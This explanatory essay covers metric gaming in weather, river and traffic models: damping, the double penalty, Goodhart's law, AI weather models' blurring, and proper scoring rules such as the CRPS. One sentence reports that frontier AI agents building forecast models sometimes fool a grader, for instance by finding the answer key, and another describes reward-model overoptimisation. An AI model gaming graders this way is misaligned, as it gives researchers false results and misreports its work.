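# Tuning models to their evaluation scores, and whether reporting every score prevents gaming

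## What is the difference between scoring well and being skilful?

A score, or metric, is a number used to judge a model, computed from the model's output and a reference, usually observations. Meteorologists, hydrologists, traffic engineers and developers of language models all rank their models by scores. Scores are supposed to measure skill, which is an improvement over some simple method that holds up on new cases. A good score is evidence of skill, but developers can also raise a score in ways that leave skill unchanged or reduce it. This is usually called metric gaming, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. It happens most easily when developers adjust a model directly against the scores by which others will judge it.

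Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, describe an imaginary agriculture minister who wants to help farmers choose when to harvest, since rain on a harvest day can spoil the crop. The minister picks a leading global weather model after checking that it has a good root mean squared error (RMSE) for rainfall in the country. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and observed amounts. But the model also predicts small amounts of rain on days that turn out dry, so it forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur. Farmers who rely on it find few days to harvest.

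The drizzle barely raises the RMSE because the errors are squared. Half a millimetre of false rain on a dry day adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, while a ten-millimetre error in a storm adds 100, as much as 400 days of false drizzle.

The minister is invented, but the bias occurs in real forecasts. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) measured it in their own model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Compared with European station data for 2023, an earlier version of AIFS predicted rain of under 1 mm much too often, and more often than the centre's physics-based model did. The developers largely fixed this by adding a final layer that turns negative rainfall values into zero during training, so the network could predict a dry day without having to hit zero exactly. The new version also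 forecast rainfall better overall, so they did not have to accept the excess drizzle to get accurate forecasts.

### Baselines and skill

A raw score means little until someone compares it with a baseline, a simple reference method that a skilful model must beat. In weather forecasting the usual baselines are climatology (the long-term record for the place and season) and persistence (the assumption that the latest weather will continue). A common way to express skill is

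skill = (model's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score),

which gives 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that only equals the baseline and a negative number for one that does worse.

The classic case is from 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. *The Finley Affair*, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), gives the pooled counts as follows.

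| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Measured against that baseline, Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86.

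Yet Finley's forecasts clearly had some value, since they caught 28 of the 51 tornado occasions and the baseline catches none. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure in the same year, the share of tornado occasions that the forecaster caught minus the share of quiet occasions that received a false warning. Finley scores 0.523 on this measure, and a forecaster who never warns scores 0. So whether Finley had skill depends on the score as well as the baseline. If his superiors had told him to maximise the percentage correct, he could have raised it by issuing no warnings, since withdrawing all 100 would have lost him 28 correct forecasts and gained him 72.

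A weak baseline similarly makes a model look better than it is. In another hypothetical case from Aitken and colleagues, a startup sells a government a rainfall model that beats climatology by 30%, when free open-source models would have beaten climatology by 45%.

### Where scores enter a model's development

Weather, climate, river-flow and traffic models are simulators, which generate the changing state of a system with many variables. AIFS, for instance, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses its own output to forecast further. With so many variables, places and lead times, one could compute a great many scores, and these scores can influence the model at four points.

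The loss is the number that training minimises. For AIFS, it is the mean squared error, with weights for the different variables. RMSE, a headline score, is the square root of the mean squared error, so the loss and the score are nearly the same thing. But a developer can train on one number and publish a different one.

Tuning means adjusting a model's settings to improve some result. Physics-based simulators need it because they contain parameters that theory does not fix. Modellers calibrate these simulators by adjusting the parameters until the output matches observations. Machine-learned models have settings for the training itself, and Moldovan and colleagues report that a more aggressive choice in the last stage of training can considerably improve headline scores. They decided against it because it would also have blurred the forecast maps.

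Scores also guide the choice among finished models. Aitken and colleagues imagine a group that trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and tests it on data from 2021 to 2025. The group chooses the model's inputs by seeing which work best in the test years, and the model does much worse in real use than it did on the test.

The last point is about selective publication. Another of their imaginary groups advertises that its model dated the last three large floods to within a day, but doesn't mention that the model predicted ten floods, some of which never happened.

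Calibration has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Forecasters often use it for the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Reliability is the better name for this, since calibration in the sense of adjusting parameters to fit past observations does not guarantee it. Simulators usually get their probabilities from an ensemble, a set of simulations of the same case that together represent the uncertainty. If 14 of 20 simulations produce rain, the simplest forecast is a 70% chance. Human forecasters have been quite reliable. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites work by Murphy and Robert Winkler in which it rained on 70% of the occasions to which forecasters gave a 70% chance. But reliability is not skill either. Someone who had announced a 1.8% chance of a tornado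 on each of Finley's 2,803 occasions would have been perfectly reliable, but the forecasts would have given no warning of the tornadoes that occurred.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into several mechanisms, two of which matter most for models.

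The simpler one is selection on an imperfect proxy. Write M for the score, G for the true quality and ε for the difference, so that M = G + ε. Whoever picks the model with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for high ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of a model with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(ε)).

When skill and noise have equal variance, half of the winner's lead is noise. Every inexact metric has this defect. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of basketball, where taller people tend to be better but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people alive.

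In the normal case the damage is limited, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often large discrepancies occur. Long tails make the law more likely to apply, whether in its weak form, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, or in its strong form, where it does harm. For a simulator, the discrepancy includes everything about the weather or the traffic that the score leaves out, so developers are unlikely to know its tail.

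The other mechanism is that the system itself changes under pressure. In Manheim's example, pupils who sit at the front of a classroom get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, they probably won't improve, and the link between seat and grade will disappear. Something similar happened in weather forecasting. For decades, the models solved the equations of physics, and a lower RMSE generally came from better physics, better observations or bigger computers. A network trained on squared error isn't bound by those equations, so it can also lower its error by smoothing its forecasts, which weakens the link between low error and a realistic atmosphere.

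The two mechanisms need different remedies. Adding test cases helps against selection because it reduces noise, but it does not help against a change in the system. In that case, the improvement in the score is real and will also appear on new cases, but the score no longer means what it did before the change.

Neither mechanism requires anyone to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical language model case in which a reward model (a model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer) learns to predict higher ratings for longer answers, because informative answers tend to be long. An optimiser that searches for high predicted ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. People can also mislead themselves, for example by trying one definition of a dry spell after another until the forecasts look skilful. By 2026, Aitken and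 colleagues were also worried about AI agents that build forecasting models, because frontier systems sometimes fool a grader, for instance by finding the answer key, and the researcher who publishes the result may not know.

### What the scores are meant to stand for

All this assumes that there is a true quality G behind the score. Murphy's 1993 essay *What is a good forecast?* is still the usual starting point for defining G for forecasts. It distinguishes three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between forecasts and what happened, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions.

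A forecast can have high quality and little value, or the reverse. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, part of the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but almost no value. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots does badly on most standard measures, but may be very useful to the person who has to write the public forecast. Murphy added that value need not rise steadily with quality unless one accounts for quality's many aspects. The minister's drizzling model, for example, had good quality by RMSE but poor value at harvest.

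Consistency differs from the other two because it is wholly under the forecaster's control and others can hardly check it (Brooks and Doswell, 1996). It matters because some scores give forecasters a reason to abandon it. For example, if an employer counts correct yes-or-no forecasts, a forecaster who believes the chance of a tornado is 28% does best to say no. Jolliffe, in *The impenetrable hedge*, uses the standard term, hedging, for any gap between judgement and forecast. Statisticians try to remove the incentive to hedge with proper scoring rules, which score probability forecasts so that the expected score is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities.

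A computer model has no private judgement to hide, so Murphy's scheme needs some adapting. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, proposes three kinds of realism for machine-learned forecasts:

- Functional realism is closeness to the truth on each occasion. One measures the distance between forecast and observation case by case, and the average over many cases is accuracy. RMSE belongs here.
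- Structural realism is statistical consistency: over many cases the forecasts should have the same average, the same variability and the same frequency of events as the observations.
- Physical realism is agreement with what scientists know about the atmosphere. A forecast fails if it shows something that the laws of physics rule out.

Forecasting drizzle on too many days is a structural fault. The earlier AIFS also had physical faults. It produced negative rainfall and, in some places, more convective rain than total rain.

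For perfect forecasts, the three kinds form a hierarchy. A forecast that always matched the observations would also have the right statistics and obey physics. A forecast with perfect statistics might still not match the observations on a given day, and one that obeys physics might neither match them nor have the right statistics. The hierarchy is little help with real models, which are far from perfect, because improving one kind can make another worse. For example, Ben-Bouallègue notes that giving a single forecast the right amount of variability can increase its squared error.

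### What could a complete table tell a reader?

An obvious response to the minister's trouble is to ask for more scores. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* advises that one or two measures are seldom enough to understand a forecast. The minister needed only one more, the frequency bias, which is the number of wet days forecast divided by the number observed. A perfect value is 1, so a value above 2 would have been hard to miss.

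But suppose the developer knows that frequency bias will be in the table. They can easily bring it to 1 by setting all forecast rain below some cut-off to zero, and raising the cut-off until the number of forecast wet days matches the number observed. Farmers benefit if the remaining wet days fall on the right dates, but the frequency bias would be 1 either way, since it only compares totals. One could add Peirce's measure, which does depend on the dates, but the developer could then choose the cut-off, or retrain the whole model, to improve that score too.

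Suppose a rule requires developers to publish every score on a prescribed list for every model they submit, but they are free to optimise all of those scores beforehand. What can a reader infer from the complete table about how a model will do on new cases, and in decisions that nobody designed a score for?

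## How can a forecast improve its score by becoming less realistic?

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, A or B, and today's observations give no hint which. If a forecaster predicts 10 mm for A and none for B, the total squared error is 0 when the storm hits A. When it hits B, the forecast is off by 10 mm in both towns, and the squared errors add up to 200. Over many such days the average is 100. Predicting no rain for either town also averages 100, because the forecast is always off by 10 mm in one town. Predicting 5 mm for both towns gives a total of 25 + 25 = 50 every time. This forecast is always wrong in both towns and describes rainfall that never happens, but its squared error is half the average of the other two.

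A forecast with the right storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that it mainly complicated comparisons between physics-based models, since a model with finer resolution has more small features to misplace. It matters more for a neural network trained on squared error, because training weakens any feature whose location the network cannot predict.

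### The arithmetic of damping

The same thing happens with any quantity that is only partly predictable. Take the temperature at one place, and measure both forecasts and observations as departures from the long-term average. Choose the units so that the observations have variance 1. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts and r their correlation with the observations. If the forecasts are unbiased,

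mean squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs = (1 − r²) + (s − r)².

The term 1 − r² depends only on how closely the forecasts follow the observations, and (s − r)² is zero when s = r. No real forecast has a correlation of 1, so the error is smallest when the forecasts vary less than the weather does. The size of a forecast's variations is usually called its activity.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.6. A full-strength forecast, one that varies as much as the weather, has an error of 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.80. Multiplying every predicted departure from average by 0.6 turns a forecast of 5 degrees above average into one of 3 degrees above. This doesn't change the correlation, but it lowers the error by a fifth, to 1 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.64. The damped forecast contains no new information about the weather, since dividing its departures by 0.6 recovers the original.

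| Forecast | Activity (s) | Correlation (r) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average every day | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Full strength | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Same forecast, damped | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Better informed, full strength | 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

To match the damped forecast's score at full strength, a forecaster would have to raise the correlation from 0.6 to 0.68, which takes real knowledge. The error column doesn't show whether a better score came from damping or from better knowledge, so a reader needs the activity as well. Damping raises the forecast's skill against the long-term average from 20% to 36%. A full-strength forecast with a correlation below 0.5 scores worse than the long-term average, even though it contains information and the average contains none.

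Damping blurs a forecast map. Subich and colleagues split each map into waves of different lengths and found that the formula holds separately at every scale. Squared error is smallest when the ratio of forecast to true wave amplitude equals the correlation between the forecast and true waves. Large weather systems are fairly predictable several days ahead, so their best amplitude is close to full strength. Small features are much less predictable, and their best amplitude may be close to zero. The map therefore keeps the large systems but loses the detail.

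This was visible in a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network. For temperature features about 400 km long, amplitude and correlation changed almost together during training. The network first smoothed these features heavily, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. When training was extended to three-day forecasts, the smoothing increased with lead time.

### Why a perfect simulator scores badly

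Imagine a simulator whose ensemble is perfectly reliable, so that the real weather behaves like one more member. Given today's observations, the possible values of tomorrow's temperature have some mean m and some variance v. The real temperature differs from m by a random amount with variance v. Any single member also differs from m by a random amount with variance v, independent of the real one. The average squared errors are therefore

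ensemble mean: v
single member: v + v = 2v.

(This assumes a large ensemble. With N members, the squared error of the mean is v(1 + 1/N).) The single member's RMSE is higher by a factor of √2, or about 41%. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to a 1974 paper by C. E. Leith.

A single run of this simulator is statistically indistinguishable from real weather, but it scores far worse than the ensemble mean, a blurred average that the atmosphere would hardly ever produce.

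Averaging also reduces error more than damping does. If a single member has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, its error is 0.80. Damping that member reduces the error to 0.64, while the ensemble mean has an error of 0.40. The difference arises because damping shrinks the predictable and unpredictable parts of the forecast alike, whereas averaging many members cancels only the unpredictable part.

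### The same optimum in river models

Hydrologists judge river-flow models mostly by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observed flow. It is a skill score whose baseline predicts the mean flow every day. In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) showed that this score too is highest when the variability of the simulated flow, relative to that of the observed flow, equals r, the correlation between the two. Calibration therefore tends to pick parameters that make the simulated flow too steady.

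They tested this on 49 Austrian river basins with a simple model that turns rainfall into river flow. For each basin they calibrated six parameters twice, once to maximise the Nash–Sutcliffe score and once to maximise an alternative that treats correlation, variability and mean flow as separate targets. Calibrating to Nash–Sutcliffe brought the variability within 10% of the observed value in only 18% of the basins, and the variability was usually too low. Calibrating to the alternative brought it within 10% in all 49 basins, with almost the same correlations. In three later years that neither calibration had used, the models tuned to Nash–Sutcliffe still tended to vary too little, so testing on fresh data would not have removed the fault.

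In three basins, the Nash–Sutcliffe score fell even though every component improved. For the Zaya River, switching from the Nash–Sutcliffe calibration to the alternative raised the correlation from 0.714 to 0.733. The ratio of simulated to observed variability went from 0.871 to 1.026, and the ratio of mean flows from 1.019 to 1.001. All three values moved closer to the ideal of 1, but the Nash–Sutcliffe score fell from 0.484 to 0.452, so choosing by that score would have selected the model that was worse on all three measures.

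### A theorem about accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that replacing squared error with another measure of closeness may reduce the conflict between closeness and realism but cannot eliminate it. They studied image restoration, where a program tries to recover a clean picture from a noisy or blurred one. In weather forecasting, today's observations correspond to the damaged picture and tomorrow's weather to the original.

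Distortion is the average dissimilarity between the restored picture and the original, by any chosen measure. Perceptual quality is measured without reference to the original, as the distance between the statistical distribution of the program's outputs and that of real pictures. This distance determines how often an ideal observer could tell the two apart, and it is close to what Ben-Bouallègue calls structural realism. For any permitted distortion D, let P(D) be the smallest such distance that any method could achieve. By the theorem, P(D) never rises as D grows, and for most of the usual distances the curve is convex. So at the limit of what is possible, a method can reduce its error only by moving further from the statistics of real pictures. Convexity makes the trade most unequal at the ends of the curve, so a program that already has nearly the lowest possible error must give up a lot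 of realism for a little more accuracy.

One example is a number that can only be −1, 0 or 1, observed through noise. The estimate with the lowest squared error is a weighted average of the three values, such as 0.4, which the number can never equal. Counting exact hits instead of squared errors eliminates these impossible estimates, but if 0 is rare enough, the best strategy is never to answer 0, just like never forecasting a tornado because tornadoes are rare.

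With squared error there is a ceiling on the price of realism. Perfect realism need never more than double the minimum error, and a random draw from the possible originals, given the damaged picture, costs exactly double. Such a draw is the counterpart of a member of a perfect ensemble. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) later derived the whole curve for squared error, and researchers still use it, for example in *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026):

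D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})².

Here D* is the minimum error, P* is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the minimum-error estimates and reality, and P is the distance one is willing to accept. For two normal distributions with the same mean, this distance is the difference between their standard deviations. In the temperature example, if the errors are normal and the forecast uses all the available information, D* is 0.64 and P* is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Requiring the right variability (P = 0) raises the error to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, the full-strength error from the table. This is a quarter more than the minimum, well short of double. The damping formula is a special case of the curve.

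The theorem describes a boundary, and a model some way from it can become both more accurate and more realistic. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold. Among the programs far from the boundary, accuracy and natural appearance could improve together, but near it, the more accurate programs produced less natural pictures. Correcting the false drizzle in AIFS also improved its rainfall forecasts overall, presumably because the model was still some way from the boundary. A lower error therefore doesn't prove that forecasts have become blurrier, and one has to look at them to find out.

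### How much of the AI models' lead was blur?

Agrawal, Carver and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Outlook*, deliberately blurred a forecast from the American GFS, a physics-based model. The forecast was a five-day prediction of atmospheric moisture for Storm Darcy, which hit northern Europe in February 2021. Smoothing the map with a standard filter lowered its RMSE by 0.1 kg per square metre. A neural network they had trained to correct GFS forecasts lowered the RMSE by 0.28, but it also blurred the map, by their measure about two-thirds as much as the filter did. This is only one storm, but it shows that smoothing can lower a real forecast's error without adding any knowledge of the weather.

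When AI models began to beat physics-based ones on RMSE, some of their lead may have come from blurring. The comparison was uneven because the AI models were trained on squared error or something close to it, while the builders of physics-based models, as Brenowitz and colleagues point out, usually try to keep single forecasts sharp. They choose numerical methods that smooth as little as possible and check that their models produce realistic winds in extreme storms.

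Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) tested for this problem in *GraphCast*. Their network had a lower RMSE than HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. They then fitted a blurring filter to each model, using 2017 data to find the damping at each scale and lead time that minimised the error, and repeated the comparison on 2018 data. GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the combinations, although the margins were generally smaller.

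That is good evidence against the idea that GraphCast won only by blurring. But the filter gave HRES limited help. It damped a given scale by the same amount everywhere on the globe and in every weather situation, whereas a network can blur more where the outcome is less certain. It also could not average over alternative outcomes, as an ensemble does. In the earlier example, filtering corresponds to the drop from 0.80 to 0.64, and the ensemble mean is at 0.40. Lam and colleagues mention comparing GraphCast with the European Centre's ensemble mean but left that for later work.

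Brenowitz and colleagues gave every model the benefit of averaging by combining its forecasts into a lagged ensemble, which consists of nine forecasts for the same moment, started at 12-hour intervals. Because weather is chaotic, the nine forecasts diverge and can serve as an ensemble. Four of them start after the nominal starting time, so no weather service could issue such a forecast, but the method is the same for every model and needs only an archive of single runs. The researchers scored the ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that gets worse both when forecasts are inaccurate and when they are overconfident.

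In single runs, GraphCast scored better than HRES and Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei, and its advantage grew with lead time. When the three were scored as lagged ensembles, they were virtually tied, and Pangu-Weather often had the best CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

The authors suspected that the cause was GraphCast's training, in which the network runs forward up to 12 six-hour steps and is adjusted to minimise the error over the whole three days. To check, they trained a different network with between 1 and 11 steps. With more steps, the error of its single runs fell significantly, but the CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean improved much less, and the spread between ensemble members collapsed. Training over more steps had partly substituted for averaging an ensemble. An ensemble built from such runs will underestimate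 the chance of unlikely events.

Brenowitz and colleagues go further and claim that any model with better deterministic skill at long lead times gets it by artificially reducing variance. Their own results do not fully support this, because some AI models beat the physics-based model when both use the same ensemble method. Lam and colleagues also found that longer training still lowered GraphCast's error after optimal blurring. So the advantage of these early AI models over physics-based ones was probably real, but smaller than tables of single-run RMSE suggested.

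### Checking error against activity

An obvious safeguard is to publish activity next to error. *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) reports both for Pangu-Weather, which was run at the European Centre from the same starting conditions as the centre's own physics-based model. In the northern winter of 2022/23, Pangu-Weather's RMSE beyond three days was as good as that of the physics-based forecast, and its activity was similar. The ensemble mean had the lowest error of all, but its activity dropped as the forecasts went further ahead, and the paper notes that it cannot be treated as a plausible state of the atmosphere.

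By these two numbers, Pangu-Weather did not seem to have improved its score by blurring its forecasts. But its maps were visibly smoother than those of the physics-based model. Large weather systems account for most of the total variation, so losing the small features hardly changed the activity. The loss was visible in its forecasts of tropical cyclones. Of the 107 cyclones that occurred in the 2018 test period, 86 appeared in the physics-based model's five-day forecasts and 61 in Pangu-Weather's. Pangu-Weather also made the cyclones too weak. Its coarser grid explains some of this, though a physics-based forecast on a similarly coarse grid predicted their intensity more accurately.

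It is better to measure activity at the scale that matters. *WeatherMesh-3* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company WindBorne Systems, computes a blur score from the strength of features with a wavelength of 500 km, roughly the size of a hurricane, and plots it against RMSE. For comparison, it also plots averages of the European Centre's ensemble forecasts, from one member up to all 51. Adding members lowers the error and increases the blur, so the points trace a practical version of the trade-off curve. For most variables and lead times, the WeatherMesh-3 model was more accurate for a given amount of blur than these averages or AIFS, and in some cases it had less error and less blur than both.

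These are a company's results for its own product, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 500 km is somewhat arbitrary. Still, a plot like this is more informative than the paper's headline result, that WeatherMesh-3 had a lower RMSE than HRES on 689 of 690 targets. Du and colleagues warn that nobody optimised HRES for RMSE. They also measured both models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. WeatherMesh-3 had trained on ERA5, but HRES does not start from it, so HRES has an error against ERA5 before the forecast begins. Lam and colleagues had avoided this problem by scoring HRES against its own later starting conditions. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) proposes probabilistic measures as a fairer way to compare the two kinds of model.

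### A loss that does not favour damping

Subich and colleagues tried to take away the incentive. The squared error from the temperature example can also be written as

1 + s² − 2rs = (1 − s)² + 2s(1 − r).

The term (1 − s)² is the cost of having the wrong activity, and 2s(1 − r) is the cost of imperfect correlation. The trouble comes from the factor s in the cost of imperfect correlation, since a model can reduce that cost by shrinking its forecasts. Their modified loss replaces this s with the larger of s² and 1:

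(1 − s)² + 2 · max(s², 1) · (1 − r).

With r = 0.6, the full-strength forecast still scores 0.80, but the damped one now scores 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96, so damping makes the score worse. The formula is applied separately at each scale so that a network cannot make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones.

They used this loss to further train an existing version of GraphCast. This took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a comparable model from scratch. In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast lost a quarter of the natural variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter ones. The retrained version stayed realistic down to wavelengths of about 160 km. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. For tropical cyclones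 over the summer of 2022, the retrained version largely corrected this weakness without making their positions less accurate.

Sharpness alone would prove little, because a network could restore the missing variation with random noise. The lagged-ensemble test was therefore borrowed to check the forecasts. The CRPS improved for most variables and lead times, and the error of the ensemble mean hardly changed. A version retrained only on single six-hour steps did have the noise problem. It had plenty of small-scale variation, but too much of it was noise, and most of its CRPS results were worse than the original's.

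With the modified loss, rainfall forecasts got worse at short lead times, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, which does not suit a loss built on waves. The finished model also has somewhat too much variation at the smallest scales. A version of GraphCast retrained on mean absolute error, with the same training schedule, still produced maps that were too smooth, but it beat the sharper modified-loss model on 8 of 12 headline CRPS results.

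### When a smooth forecast is the right answer

However, if someone asks for the expected value of tomorrow's rainfall at each place, the smooth map is the correct answer, and it has the lowest squared error because it is correct. In the opening example, 5 mm is the true expected rainfall in each town. That forecast would suit a water company that wants to know how much rain to expect on average over many such days.

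The map misleads people who read it as a possible state of the weather, because neither town will get 5 mm. If each town issues a flood warning when its forecast reaches 8 mm, neither will ever issue one, even though each floods half the time.

Gupta and colleagues describe the same division in river flow. In a simulation of the Pitten River calibrated to the Nash–Sutcliffe score, the slope of observed against simulated flow was 0.96, so the model's predictions were on average about right for the flows that followed. The slope of simulated against observed flow was only 0.77, so the model tended to predict too little flow when the river was in flood. The model is therefore adequate for estimating what flow to expect given a forecast, but not for reproducing floods.

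Smooth forecasts also cause errors in calculations that use them. The power in wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 5 or 15 metres per second, the expected speed is 10, and its cube is 1,000. But the average of the two cubes is 1,750, so an engineer who put the expected speed into the formula would underestimate the expected power by 43%, even though a forecast of 10 has the lowest expected squared error.

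The reply does not fully cover models like GraphCast, because their output is not quite an expected value either. Lam and colleagues found that the network blurs about optimally up to the three days covered by its training, but forecasts further ahead need more blurring to minimise the error. Its ten-day forecasts are too smooth to be a possible state of the weather and too sharp to be an average of the possible states. Some newer models avoid this ambiguity because they are trained on probabilistic scores and produce an ensemble, from which users can take a single member or the mean.

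## Is there one right loss for a complex simulator?

Squared error favours blurred forecasts because it applies to a single number, and the best single number is an average. An obvious remedy is to ask for probabilities and score them with a proper scoring rule.

Write S(F, y) for the score of a forecast distribution F when y occurs, with lower scores better. For Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if stating one's true belief G gives the best expected score:

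E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every forecast F, when Y follows G.

The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Weather forecasters mostly use the CRPS, the score from the lagged-ensemble tests. Its formula is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, such as two members of an ensemble. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and what happened. The second is a credit for spread, without which forecasters would do best to state their median as a certainty. A forecast of one definite value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

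The storm drops 10 mm on one of two towns with equal probability, so the honest forecast for each town is a 50% chance of 10 mm and a 50% chance of none. Whether or not the town is hit, draws from this forecast are on average 5 mm from the outcome and 5 mm from each other. The CRPS subtracts half the second distance from the first, which gives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A definite forecast of 5 mm is also 5 mm from the outcome but has no spread to subtract, so it scores 5. Under squared error, this blurred forecast beat both of the definite forecasts that put the storm in one town. Under the CRPS it only ties with them on average, and the honest forecast beats all three.

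Hedging doesn't pay either. If the true chance of the 10 mm is p and the forecaster states q, the expected CRPS is

10 · [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

The first part comes from uncertainty in the weather, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when q = p. Without the factor of 10, the same formula covers yes-or-no events. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 28% chance of a tornado. When the employer counted correct answers, the forecaster did best to say "no". Under this formula, the forecaster expects a score of 0.28 for saying "no" and 0.20 for saying 28%.

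For a general distribution, the CRPS adds up such squared errors in the stated chance of less than 1 mm, of less than 2 mm, and so on over all thresholds. A proper score also removes the conflict between accuracy and the right variability because, as Ben-Bouallègue points out, making probabilities more reliable always improves the score.

### Training on the CRPS

In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a weather model at the European Centre with the score as its loss. The network receives random noise as an extra input, so several runs from the same starting state give different forecasts. Training compares this small ensemble with the weather that followed. An earlier AIFS trained on squared error loses fine detail over ten days, but the new ensemble's members show no visible blurring. For most variables and lead times up to about two weeks, the new model outperformed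 the centre's physics-based ensemble.

The loss needed a repair first. In a small ensemble, the usual estimate of the second term counts the zero distance between each member and itself, so it understates the spread. The "fair" CRPS leaves these zeros out. For two members it is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

If the observed temperature is 10 degrees and the first member is exactly right, the remaining terms cancel for any value of the second member, so an ensemble of 10 degrees and 1,000 degrees gets a perfect score of 0. The same happens in a larger ensemble when all members but one equal the observation. Lang and colleagues were concerned because machine-learned models usually train with low-precision numbers, which makes exact ties more likely. They therefore used 95% of the fair score plus 5% of the ordinary one, which gives the ensemble of 10 and 1,000 degrees a penalty of about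 12. The fair score is sound for comparing finished ensembles, but an optimiser can run into cases that hardly matter in a comparison.

### What scoring place by place leaves out

Suppose two towns each have a 10% chance of flooding tomorrow. The chance that both flood is 1% if the floods are unrelated, but 10% if one river always floods both together. The difference matters to a regional emergency service with enough pumps for only one town, but each town's CRPS depends only on its own forecast and outcome. Counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per town in both cases. The CRPS therefore doesn't penalize a forecaster who says the floods are unrelated when they always happen together.

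Statisticians call the forecast for one variable at one place a marginal distribution, and the forecast for all variables at all places together the joint distribution. The CRPS is strictly proper for each marginal. Its sum over a map is proper but not strictly proper for the joint distribution, because many joint distributions share the same marginals.

The energy score extends the CRPS by replacing the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two whole maps:

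E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

The energy score does respond to dependence between the two towns' floods. If they always flood together, a forecast with the right joint risk has an expected score of 0.127, while one that treats the floods as independent has 0.137. On a large map, though, a mistake about local dependence barely changes the score, because the distance combines so many separate differences that it is nearly the same whether or not neighbouring places vary together.

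The variogram score works on pairs of places. In its simplest form, it takes the observed difference between two places, subtracts the average difference in the forecast, and squares the result:

(|y₁ − y₂| − E|X₁ − X₂|)².

Towns that always flood together never differ, so the right forecast scores 0. The forecast of unrelated floods implies an 18% chance that exactly one town floods, so it scores 0.18², or 0.032. But adding 5 mm of rain to the forecast for every place doesn't change the differences between places, so this score can only supplement the CRPS. Someone also has to decide which pairs count and how much, because the finer version of AIFS-CRPS has 542,080 grid points, which make about 147 billion pairs for a single variable.

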